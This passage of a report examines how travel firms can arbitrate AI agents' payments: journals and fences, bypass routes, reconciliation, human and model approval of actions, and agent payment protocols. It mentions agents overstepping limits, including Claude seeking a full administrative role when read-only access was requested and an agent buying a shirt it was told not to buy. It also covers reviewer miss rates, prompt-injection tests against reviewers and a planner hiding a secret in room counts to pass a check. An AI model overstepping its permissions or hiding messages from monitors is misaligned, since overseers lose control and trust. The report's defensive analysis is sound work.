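| Deliver | *i* is in *R* | *i* moves from *R* to *E* |
| Cancel | At any time | *i* leaves *R* |
| Fence | At any time | The fence goes up |

Here "cancel" means that the right has really gone. A cancellation request that the provider ignores changes nothing in the model.

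The closure theorem has three parts. Let *s* be a state in which the fence is up, and let *t* be any later state. First,

*J*(*t*) = *J*(*s*) and *R*(*t*) ∪ *E*(*t*) ⊆ *J*(*s*)

The journal has stopped growing, and it contains every payment that has happened or still could. Second, if no payment in the journal has a remaining right in state *s*, then

*R*(*t*) = ∅ and *E*(*t*) = *E*(*s*)

No further payment can happen. If the firm also has a truthful report for each journal entry, the entries reported as paid are exactly the payments that happened.

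The proof first shows that everything in *R* or *E* is always also in *J*. This holds at the start because all the lists are empty. A grant adds a right only for a payment already in *J*, delivery moves an existing right to *E*, and cancellation only removes one. Once the fence is up, the record and grant steps are unavailable, so *J* stays fixed and *R* can't gain anything. If no journal entry has a right left, *R* must be empty, so nothing can be delivered. The list of past payments therefore can't change, and truthful reports on the journal identify every payment on it.

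Nandi and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. They also removed eight of the conditions in their models one at a time, including the rule that recording comes before permission. Lean rejected all eight altered proofs, so the arguments depend on those conditions.

The table follows a trip with a completed flight payment *f* and the unanswered $200 hotel payment *h*.

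| Event | Journal | Remaining rights | Payments made | What the firm knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline has confirmed the flight payment | *f* | None | *f* | It has paid for the flight |
| The arbiter records the hotel payment | *f*, *h* | None | *f* | The hotel payment has no permission yet |
| The arbiter grants permission and sends the request | *f*, *h* | *h* | *f* | The hotel payment may happen |
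| No reply arrives; the firm pauses the agent and raises the fence | *f*, *h* | *h* | *f* | The hotel payment may still happen |
| The provider pays the hotel, and the reply is lost | *f*, *h* | None | *f*, *h* | Nothing new |
| The provider reports the outcome | *f*, *h* | None | *f*, *h* | Both payments happened, and the books can close |

In the fifth row, no more payments are possible, but the operator cannot know that. The firm needs the provider's report to close the epoch. If the provider never reports, the epoch stays open and the arbiter keeps the $200 reserved.

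A lost reply can also leave the firm without a payment's reference number. Some providers, including Stripe, let a client create a payment object first and activate it later. In Nandi and colleagues' model of this, the arbiter creates the object, records its reference number in the journal, and only then activates it. If the reply to the first step is lost, the provider may keep an object that the firm has no record of, but this is harmless as long as nobody can activate the object without first recording it.

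### How the guarantee can fail

Two counterexamples show what happens when the firm skips part of the method. In one, the arbiter records the hotel payment, grants permission and then raises the fence. The payment still goes through, because the fence stops only new payments and nothing has discharged the earlier permission.

In the other, a payment bypasses the arbiter. Suppose an employee pays $140 for a room upgrade with a company card. The journal still contains only *f* and *h*, both with accurate outcomes, so the books appear to balance.

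No audit of the arbiter's own records can reveal the upgrade. Two trips could have the same journal entries, provider reports and fence record, even though only one of them includes the $140 payment. An auditor who sees only those records has to reach the same verdict on both trips, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. Numbering the entries helps to reveal a missing entry, but the upgrade was never given a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

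Nandi and colleagues tested this with 2,048 generated records. Their stricter audit rule, which checked for the fence and for gaps in the numbering, gave the right answer when every payment went through the arbiter but could miss a payment that bypassed it. In a separate simulation, the provider captured 200 cents in one run and 300 in another, but the arbiter got identical results in both when it looked up the payments it knew about.

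### Testing the method

The researchers built a working arbiter and connected it to a simulated payment provider. They tested 144 different orders of events on a single payment, including orders in which the fence was in place before the request was sent. They ran each order with a normal reply, a lost reply and a request that the arbiter had prepared but never sent. They ran each combination with and without reopening the databases after every step, making 864 schedules.

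In every schedule, the arbiter did what a separately written checker predicted. The arbiter resolved 768 schedules and correctly left 96 open because a right to pay remained.

Another test used simple scripts in place of agents. Scripts that only retried, or only polled the arbiter's stored status, resolved none of their eight cases. The script that had the arbiter check with the provider after each attempt resolved six of eight, and the other two were still pending at the provider. Repeated requests produced no new evidence but did no harm, because every script caused exactly eight capture attempts, one per case, however many requests it sent.

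The researchers also ran 84 cases in which several workers shared one journal, and the first version of this test exposed a fault in six cases. One worker queried the provider about a payment, received the answer that it still needed capturing, and paused before recording this. A second worker queried the provider later and recorded the final outcome. The first worker then recorded its older answer. Both answers had been correct when the provider gave them, but the arbiter treated them as contradictory and refused to close the books.

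The fix locks the journal from the moment a worker queries the provider until it has recorded the response, so an older reading can't be recorded after a newer one. With this fix, the arbiter resolved 66 of the 84 cases, correctly left 18 pending and reported no false conflicts. However, while one worker waits for a slow provider, no other worker can write to the journal, so the firm needs a short time limit on requests to providers.

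None of this shows how a real provider behaves. The simulator never misreported an outcome or charged twice for one payment, and the theorem assumes the same of the provider. An earlier prototype ran against Stripe's test mode, but it made only nine requests, and its client program could read the arbiter's access key. The model also leaves out refunds, partial captures and monetary totals. If a hotel can charge a deposit and then the balance under one reference number, the firm needs a more detailed journal than this one.

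### Closing every other route

All of this depends on complete mediation, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. The arbiter has to control every route to a payment, and Nandi and colleagues include second credentials, human operators, service endpoints and recovery procedures among these routes. A travel firm would probably find several of them.

| Route around the arbiter | Why the fence misses it | What the firm can do |
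|---|---|---|
| A second access key or company card | The provider accepts it without contacting the arbiter | Keep working credentials only in the arbiter and cancel the others |
| An employee using the provider's website | The employee can make a payment by hand | Have staff submit payments through the arbiter |
| A browser that is still logged in | Revoking an access key may not end the browser session | End all sessions and remove saved cards |
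| Automatic retries by the provider | A payment can go through without a new request | Turn off retries, or count a failed payment as pending until no retry can follow |

The last route also affects what counts as a final outcome. A provider may mark a payment "failed" today and retry it tomorrow. In *TrustBound*, an outcome is final only if it permanently rules out another payment, so the arbiter can't rely on the status name. A hotel creates a similar problem if it has stored the firm's card number and can charge for a missed stay.

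*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) recommends keeping credentials away from agents, restricting their network connections and making them use tools that the arbiter controls. These measures are easier to apply to agents than to people. An employee may need a company card, for example, when a traveller is stranded at midnight and the arbiter is down.

Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent can keep direct access to a service if the safety argument covers everything it could do there. For example, the firm could give the employee a virtual card with a hard limit of $100 and count the whole $100 as reserved. The trip would stay within budget even if the arbiter had no record of a purchase, provided the card company enforced the limit. But the firm would still need the card's records to close its books exactly.

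### What two related systems guarantee

Recording an action before sending it is also central to *Agent libOS*, the runtime that gives each operation one lasting identity. Zhang has the runtime save what it intends to do, check permissions again just before contacting the provider, and then classify the outcome. After a crash, the runtime handles an operation in one of three ways:

- If it has no saved intention, it never contacted the provider about the operation.
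- If it has a saved intention and proof that it didn't send the request, it abandons the operation and releases what it had reserved.
- If it may have sent the request, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not send the request again.

The runtime can check an unknown outcome with the provider only if a developer has set up a reconciliation procedure for that service. Otherwise, it can flag the task for a person. Zhang does not claim that every action happens exactly once or that the runtime can undo external effects. The protection doesn't cover programs that bypass the runtime, and an administrator with access to its database can change the records. The travel firm would get a reliable list of actions sent through the runtime, but it would still have to find out what happened to the unresolved ones.

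In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, agents run inside an isolated environment called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials. The Airlock makes a tool call only after checking the agent's mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that even a malicious agent can't break the contract's constraints, as long as their assumptions about the Airlock, the tools and the outside services hold.

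For payments, the Airlock adds an entry to a protected ledger before it sends an instruction to the provider. It never removes or lowers an entry, even after a timeout. For each payment,

amount charged ≤ limit issued to the provider ≤ limit in the ledger

Adding these up over all payments shows that the total charged can't exceed the total in the ledger. If the ledger total is within the family's 2,000 EUR budget, so are the charges. This also holds for charges that arrive after the contract ends, as long as nobody can issue new payment instructions and the provider respects the existing limits.

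This guarantee corresponds to the second statement in the table at the start of this section. It limits what a family could spend, but it doesn't show which payments happened or when the last one can occur. It also can't make a hotel honour a genuine confirmation or correct a contract that leaves out something the family wanted. An agent that fails to find a proof in time can't act, even if its action would have been safe. The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract, so a firm with separate flight and hotel agents would have to extend it. The paper's proofs were checked by computer, but it leaves tests of practical usefulness to future work.

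### Daily reconciliation

Finance teams commonly look for missing and unexpected payments by comparing their own records with those of payment providers and banks, often daily. They match transactions by reference number, amount and date, then investigate any that don't match. Some differences are due only to timing, such as when a payment made just before midnight appears in the next day's report. Others can arise when a provider combines many payments into one bank transfer after deducting its fees.

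The table shows what the travel firm might find the morning after it paused the hotel agent.

| Firm's ledger | Provider's report | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| $620 flight, paid | $620 paid | Nothing, because the records match |
| $200 hotel, unresolved | $200 paid | Mark the payment as made |
| $70 airport transfer, unresolved | No entry | Keep the $70 reserved and ask the provider for a final status |
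| No entry | $140 paid | Find out who paid and by which route |

The $70 payment could still be processing, so its absence from a daily report doesn't justify releasing the money. The $140 payment is for the room upgrade, which could not have been found from the arbiter's own records. It appears here because the provider lists charges regardless of who requested them.

Salas tested this kind of comparison with local programs standing in for an arbiter and an outside service. The arbiter recorded 18 actions. When no program bypassed it, the outside service also recorded 18, and the comparison raised no false alarms. In another test, programs used their own credentials to bypass the arbiter and produced eight more effects. The arbiter's records were internally consistent but contained none of the eight. Comparing them with the outside service's journal revealed all eight in 61 to 130 milliseconds.

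The test assumed that the outside journal was complete. A real firm must include in its comparison every card, bank account and payment provider through which someone could spend its money. For effects that involve no payment, it also needs other records, such as the hotel's list of bookings or the mail server's log of sent messages.

The comparison only finds effects that have already happened. With a daily check, the firm may not notice a payment made at 9 a.m. until the next morning, when the deadline for free cancellation may have passed.

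## Who or what should decide between conflicting requests?

Reconciliation shows a firm what its agents have already bought, but the arbiter has to settle two questions while they are still buying. The first is whether the firm permits an action, which depends on the customer's instructions, the budget and the firm's rules. The second is which action should go ahead when several are permitted but can't all happen. For example, if two agents request the last room, even a careful check of permissions may show only that either could have it.

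### Four ways to give out the last room

Suppose the firm holds one $350 room at a hotel that is otherwise full. An agent requests it for Carla, who could stay next door for $360. Four seconds later, another agent requests it for Deniz, whose only alternative costs $470. Both customers can afford any of these rooms. The firm serves business accounts first, and only Carla has one.

| Rule | Who gets the room | Cost of both customers' rooms | What the arbiter needs to know | How an agent could exploit the rule |
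|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Carla | $820 | Which request arrived first | Request rooms before knowing whether the customer needs them |
| Fixed priority | Carla | $820 | Each customer's rank | Claim a higher rank |
| Auction | Deniz | $710, plus the winning payment | Each agent's bid | Agree with the other agent to bid low |
| Central optimization | Deniz | $710 | What each customer's alternatives cost | Hide a cheap alternative |

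First come, first served is the only rule that the arbiter can apply as soon as a request arrives. Under the other three, it has to wait for rival requests, perhaps for a minute, while the firm's own hold on the room runs down. If it answered Carla's agent immediately, she would get the room whatever rule the firm had chosen. The drawback of first come, first served is that fast agents win, and so do agents that request rooms early just in case. Short holds or deposits discourage such early requests.

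Fixed priority works best when the arbiter takes each rank from the firm's customer records, because agents that can mark their own requests as urgent will probably do so for most of them. Low-ranked customers may never get a scarce room unless their rank rises while they wait.

In an auction, each agent bids what it would pay on top of the $350. The room is worth at most $10 extra to Carla and $120 to Deniz. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, Deniz gets the room for an extra $10. Neither agent can gain by misstating its value, because its bid affects only whether it wins, and the other bid sets the price. Carla's agent could win by bidding $130, but it would then pay $120 to save $10. This reasoning fails if the agents collude, or if they spend the firm's money without a limit. An auction also favours richer customers, even when a poorer customer's alternative is much worse.

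In central optimization, the arbiter compares the alternatives directly and picks the cheapest combination. It can check hotel prices itself, so Carla's agent couldn't easily hide the $360 room. It would be harder to check a claim that Carla must stay in this hotel because she can't walk far. For most rooms, the saving probably doesn't justify the extra information and the wait, but a $110 saving might.

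### What happens when people approve actions

Fixed rules work well for enforcing spending limits and catching outdated information. A program can consistently refuse any purchase that brings the cost of a trip above $1,000 or relies on an outdated travel date. But it can't determine whether a customer wanted the $12 travel insurance, even if it fits the budget. Someone has to judge whether the purchase matches the request, and the obvious choice is the customer.

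*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people with no software background. They supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, including an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying insurance or a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for four categories, including spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

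| | Person decides every action | Model refers doubtful actions to the person | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| People who approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The group's approval rates could be higher partly because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts and so wasn't counted. But that can't explain much of the difference for the lounge pass, because 31 of 35 participants had chosen "ask" for spending.

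The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If it had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the task required. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which they may have found useful, and nobody was spending real money.

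Anthropic has larger figures from Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step. In an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

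The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a customer paying for a holiday, but other studies also find that people overlook mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people. They could describe times when they had paid less attention but might not notice it as it happened.

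People who supervise agents catch some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative shop designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted its choice of bin bags and realised they might be too small only after returning to the site.

### Asking people less often and more clearly

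Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people still pay attention to some kinds of question. A travel customer might look more closely at one proposed trip than at 18 separate steps.

Prompts also need to describe consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt might show a script's name without describing what it would do to the user's files. A useful prompt for the travel firm would show the price, date and cancellation terms, and which other customer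 wants the same room.

Even a well-informed answer can be ambiguous. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If a customer refuses a $450 room, the agent needs to determine whether a $440 room would also be too expensive. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired of answering.

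### A model as the decider

A model can compare an action with the request behind it. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A separate model that reviews Claude's actions detected the mismatch and stopped the assignment.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic made the reviewer the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

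The reviewer scored lower in other tests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate of 17% on 52 actions, collected by Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their instructions, and of up to 81% in outside testing. In the outside testing, 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer because they fell outside its scope. A firm using the best available model could still miss purchases that don't pass through it. All these figures come from coding agents, so they don't show how often a model would approve the wrong hotel booking.

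Attackers can also try to mislead a reviewer with instructions hidden in a web page. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 such attacks, each repeated ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's reviewer and 19% with full access and no reviewer. The newest Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's reviewer helped.

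### Reviewing a whole task before anything leaves

These deciders mostly look at one action at a time, but the problem may come from a combination of actions. *Cordon* describes an agent that investigates a fault, reads a log containing an access key, summarises it, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. An AI travel agent could similarly reveal a passport number by copying it into its notes and then including it in an email to a restaurant.

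*Cordon* handles a task in this way:

1. It applies file changes to a temporary copy and puts messages and other external effects in an outbox.
2. It records which results the agent used to produce each later result, so it can trace the message back to the log even if the agent has reworded everything.
3. When the agent has finished, it checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the firm's policy.
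4. If the task passes, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved effects. Otherwise, it discards the changes and sends nothing.

A person may have to approve some effects before they happen. Each approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time, so permission to email a hotel doesn't extend to other recipients.

The researchers tested *Cordon* on 45 tasks in which an agent would leak a secret, change a sensitive file or delete many files. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects went through. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five afterwards and missed 26. *Cordon* stopped all 45. This perfect score is less surprising because the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that *Cordon* checks for and also built the versions of the competing defences.

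*Cordon* made little difference to how often the agent completed ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a set of customer-service tasks with it and 87.5% without it, and every task in a command-line set either way. On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected everything, because rejected tasks ended early. Accepting everything took one approval per task. The paper doesn't report how many approvals ordinary tasks would need, which matters if people stop reading approval requests after 50.

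None of the experiments involved purchases or agents competing for the same item. *Cordon* decides whether a task's effects may go ahead, so it could approve Carla's and Deniz's bookings separately. The firm would still need one of the four allocation rules.

### Tasks that cannot wait for the final check

The runtime can hold a confirmation email until the final check, but it can't hold requests whose results the agent needs to finish the task. These include buying a ticket when the agent needs the booking reference to choose a seat, asking a hotel whether it can provide a cot, and asking a service to text a login code.

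The firm can divide such a task in two. The arbiter checks everything up to the ticket purchase, releases the purchase, and starts a second task once the booking reference arrives. But if the second check finds a problem with the trip, it's too late to stop the purchase. So the agent should collect prices and place holds before the first check.

### Authorize first, commit later

Even a correct approval can go out of date before the agent uses it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by separating permission from execution. The first step, authorizeEffect, checks that the action still belongs to the approved task and that the agent is using current information. If so, it issues a single-use reservation for that exact action. The reservation covers only permission to act and does not set aside any money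 or a room.

In the second step, commitEffect, the system accepts only the action named in the reservation. It records the result, updates what the agent may do next and uses up the reservation in one indivisible operation. It handles repeated and altered requests much as Stripe does with idempotency keys.

Suppose the arbiter authorizes a $620 ticket for 14 June, and the customer then moves the trip to 21 June. The change cancels the authorization, so the agent can't use it to buy the old ticket and has to ask again. The arbiter can allow or deny the new request. If it lacks the information to decide, it blocks the action until it has better information or a person approves.

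Permission also depends on what has already happened. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent may select unreviewed software or direct live traffic to the selected version, but not both until someone has reviewed the software. A list of permitted actions would not prevent this combination, because each step is allowed on its own.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 48 pairs of cases, each with one valid plan and one that had drifted from the approved task. The system completed all 48 valid plans and let none of the others reach a forbidden state. A simpler check that saw the complete history of actions still let 11 of the drifted cases through, because their faults lay in details such as outdated information or access to the wrong resources. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and the 48 pairs have only 25 distinct structures. The tests also used no real providers. The firm would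 still have to treat a purchase with an unknown outcome as in doubt.

### An arbiter that acts only on conflicts

Checking every action takes time. In *Cordon*'s tests, the system's own work accounted for 22% to 23% of the running time, not counting the wait for approvals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a lighter approach in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. Agents handle routine work among themselves, and a separate arbiter agent steps in only when one of them asks it to resolve a conflict. AWS warns that an arbiter involved in every interaction would become a bottleneck.

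The arbiter follows policies that the firm keeps in a separate store and can change without reinstalling the arbiter. It ranks requests by priority when agents compete for a resource, and compares the agents' confidence when their decisions conflict. If an action has broken a constraint, the arbiter gives instructions for undoing the action. It passes unresolved cases to a person. The guidance includes no experiments.

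An agent's stated confidence can be informative. In Heng's hidden-event tasks, the model's confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. But those tasks did not reward exaggeration, and if confidence decided disputes, a developer who wanted an agent to book more rooms could instruct it to sound certain.

A bigger difficulty is that agents have to notice a conflict before they can report it, and a shared budget isn't the only kind they can miss. Heng gives an abstract example with three agents that works just as well for a trip to a concert:

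- The flight and hotel agents agree that the customer should check in on the day the flight lands.
- The hotel and concert agents agree that check-in should be on the day of the concert.
- The flight and concert agents agree that the customer should land the day before the concert.

Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three can't. If the agents compare only the dates each considers possible, every pair finds dates that work, and nobody calls the arbiter. They may not discover the conflict until one has bought a non-refundable ticket.

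Heng argues that a manager agent is "no substitute" for a system that holds the shared information and can refuse an action. A manager is another model working from what it can see, so the theorem about situations that look alike applies to it too. If its summary shows only that some money is left, it can't tell whether the balance covers a $500 purchase, because the balance might be $600 or $60. A dedicated planner didn't keep the TeamBench teams within their command budget either.

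A central coordinator can work if it holds the shared facts itself. With the travel dates, the budget and all the bookings, it could check the three concert rules together. This suggests using ordinary software to check every purchase against limits and shared facts, and using a model only when intent is unclear or two permitted requests compete. AWS's arbiter could handle those cases, provided the software reports any conflict instead of relying on the agents to notice it. A person would then decide the few remaining cases, ideally while the firm still has the room on hold.

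## Can one arbiter serve agents with different owners?

A travel firm can require its own agents to buy through its arbiter, but it can't require this of a customer's personal shopping agent or a rival firm's agents. One arbiter can serve all these agents only if their owners accept its decisions, or if it controls something the agents can't get elsewhere.

A hotel's booking system already arbitrates between agents with different owners when they want the same room. But it can't check whether a room and a flight together fit a customer's budget, because it has no record of the flight.

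### Four places for an arbiter

| Place | What it can see | What it can refuse | Why owners would accept it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | The company's budget, orders and requests | Any purchase that has to pass through it | The company owns both the agents and the money | Outsiders would have to show a competitor their customers and budgets |
| At the airline or hotel | Every request for its own seats or rooms | Any booking of them | Nobody can get the seat or room without it | It may favour its owner's sales, and it can't check the rest of the trip |
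| At a payment network | Payments that use its cards or accounts | Those payments | Buyers and sellers already have contracts with it | It charges fees, learns about people's spending and misses other ways of paying |
| In a record shared by the parties | Whatever they publish | Nothing, unless each party's software obeys it | No single company has to run it | Competitors want to keep prices and budgets secret |

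A payment network can stop a charge, although it controls neither the trip nor the room. It could be a good place to enforce a spending limit if all the spending went through it. But if the customer pays for the flight by card and the hotel by bank transfer, neither network can add up the two amounts. And if two agents each book a room that the customer pays for on arrival, there is no charge to refuse until then, which is too late to prevent the duplicate booking.

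A shared record can prove who promised what, but it can't stop a hotel from selling a promised room to someone else. If that happens, the customer can only use the signed promise as evidence in a complaint.

### What payment protocols for agents check

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, a pre-release going by its number, and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. Version 0.2 lets agents buy things while the customer is away, as The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* explains.

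AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. When the customer is away, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates with conditions such as a price limit and a list of merchants. The customer approves them on a trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key.
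2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs its exact contents and price.
3. The agent uses its key to sign "closed" mandates for that one order.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the customer's conditions and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the order against the conditions that apply to it.
5. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

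AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software to do the checking. A deceived agent might still choose a bad hotel, but it couldn't exceed the price limit or pay a merchant that isn't on the list.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol covers checkout. According to the protocol's *Documentation*, an agent opens a checkout session with a seller, chooses a delivery option and completes the payment. It pays with a token that carries an allowance, which the protocol's *Delegate payment* limits to a maximum amount, an expiry time, one merchant and one checkout session. In May 2026, Stripe listed the version of 17 April as the latest. Adyen also offers the protocol to its merchants.

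Google's mandates can work inside another checkout protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (version dated 25 August 2026) requires both the business and the agent's platform to declare support before the mandates become active.

Visa and Mastercard each have a programme for agents on their own network. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests so that a merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that stand in for a card number. Mastercard also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what a customer approved. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to FIDO, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

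The card industry is also trying to connect these systems. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to look up what the consumer authorized. McConvey (2026) describes a similar effort to make the companies' protocols work together in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. But PYMNTS doubts that a single protocol will win, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). If that is right, an arbiter built into any one protocol would miss some of the consumer's purchases.

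### Two valid purchases can still break a budget

Suppose a customer wants to spend at most $1,000 on a trip and signs two open AP2 mandates. One lets the flight agent spend up to $700, and the other lets the hotel agent spend up to $500. The limits total $1,200 because a cheap flight would leave more money for the room. The agents then find a $620 ticket and a $450 room, which together cost $1,070.

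| Check | Flight | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer authorize this agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the mandate allow this merchant? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the price within the mandate's limit? | Yes, $620 of $700 | Yes, $450 of $500 |
| Does the whole trip cost $1,000 or less? | No one checks | No one checks |

Both purchases go through without a forged signature or misused token, and the trip costs $1,070. Even a company that processed both payments would have no reason to refuse the second, since neither mandate includes the $1,000 limit. The same could happen with two allowances under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, because each covers a single checkout.

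AP2's budget condition could help. The software that checks a payment adds its price to everything already approved under the same mandate and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget. The customer could therefore sign one reusable mandate with a $1,000 budget for both purchases. The mandate would have to name the airline and the hotel without listing the flight and the room, because an agent can't split a list of exact items between several checkouts. But an open mandate names one agent's key, and version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The travel firm would therefore need an internal arbiter that holds the key and buys for both agents.

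AP2 also forbids an agent from signing a second order under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, unless the mandate allows repeated purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lets credential providers, card networks and payment processors refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require them to. The rule wouldn't prevent a double booking when a customer repeats a chat request by email and signs a new mandate each time.

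Sometimes the missing information concerns a single purchase. In the Fortune commentary *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 (S. 5051) would have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying what a user delegated, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

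*Cedulon* (2026), one contributor's Internet-Draft and not an IETF standard, proposes a common format for comparing agents' receipts with a payment network's records. Like a firm's daily reconciliation, this comparison would find a payment without a receipt only after the money had moved.

### Three hotels and one airline

If payment companies can't see the whole trip, perhaps the parties could keep a shared record of it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) tests this idea on a hypothetical airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. The airline has 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED) to spend, and no single hotel can take everyone.

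| Hotel | Rooms | Opening price per room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | AED 640 | AED 76,800 |
| B | 100 | AED 580 | AED 58,000 |
| C | 80 | AED 650 | AED 52,000 |
| All three | 300 | | AED 186,800 |

The airline could accept all three offers and have AED 13,200 left. In the example, it gets hotel A down to AED 600, which lowers the total to AED 182,000.

The hotels compete with each other, so the airline has to hide each offer from the other two. It also wants to hide its budget and the number of rooms it still needs. Suppose it has accepted B's offer and A's lower one, leaving AED 70,000 for the last 80 rooms. If hotel C knew this, it could raise its price from AED 650 to as much as AED 875 a room, and the airline could still pay.

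Eberhardt and Habiba's system, Talea, stores agents' messages as signed records using the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. An acceptance refers to the exact version of an offer, so neither side can change the terms later. But the protocol can't restrict who reads a particular record, and other people may still have copies after it is deleted. The airline therefore needs a separate restricted channel for each hotel, plus a private record that links the three deals.

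Hotel A can then read only its own exchange with the airline, which it could also have kept as a file of signed messages. The shared record has become three separate channels, and only the airline can see the total. Eberhardt and Habiba argue that this would happen with any technology, because the secrecy is a business requirement. The airline's software has to enforce the AED 200,000 limit and each hotel's software decides about its own rooms, so the record adds proof of what they agreed but doesn't arbitrate.

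The companies also remain exposed to each other. Like the travel firm's ledger, Talea's rules keep money reserved until the outcome is known, so if hotel A never answers, AED 72,000 stays reserved.

Even separate channels can leak information. The airline asks hotel A for AED 560 because B has offered AED 580. A can't read B's offer but may guess that the airline has a cheaper alternative. Checking the format of outgoing messages doesn't prevent this, since AED 560 is an ordinary price. In one test, a planner encoded a secret by requesting either 20 or 21 rooms, and both versions passed the check. Eberhardt and Habiba point to two known remedies: limiting how much each message may reveal, or replacing bargaining with a sealed-bid tender.

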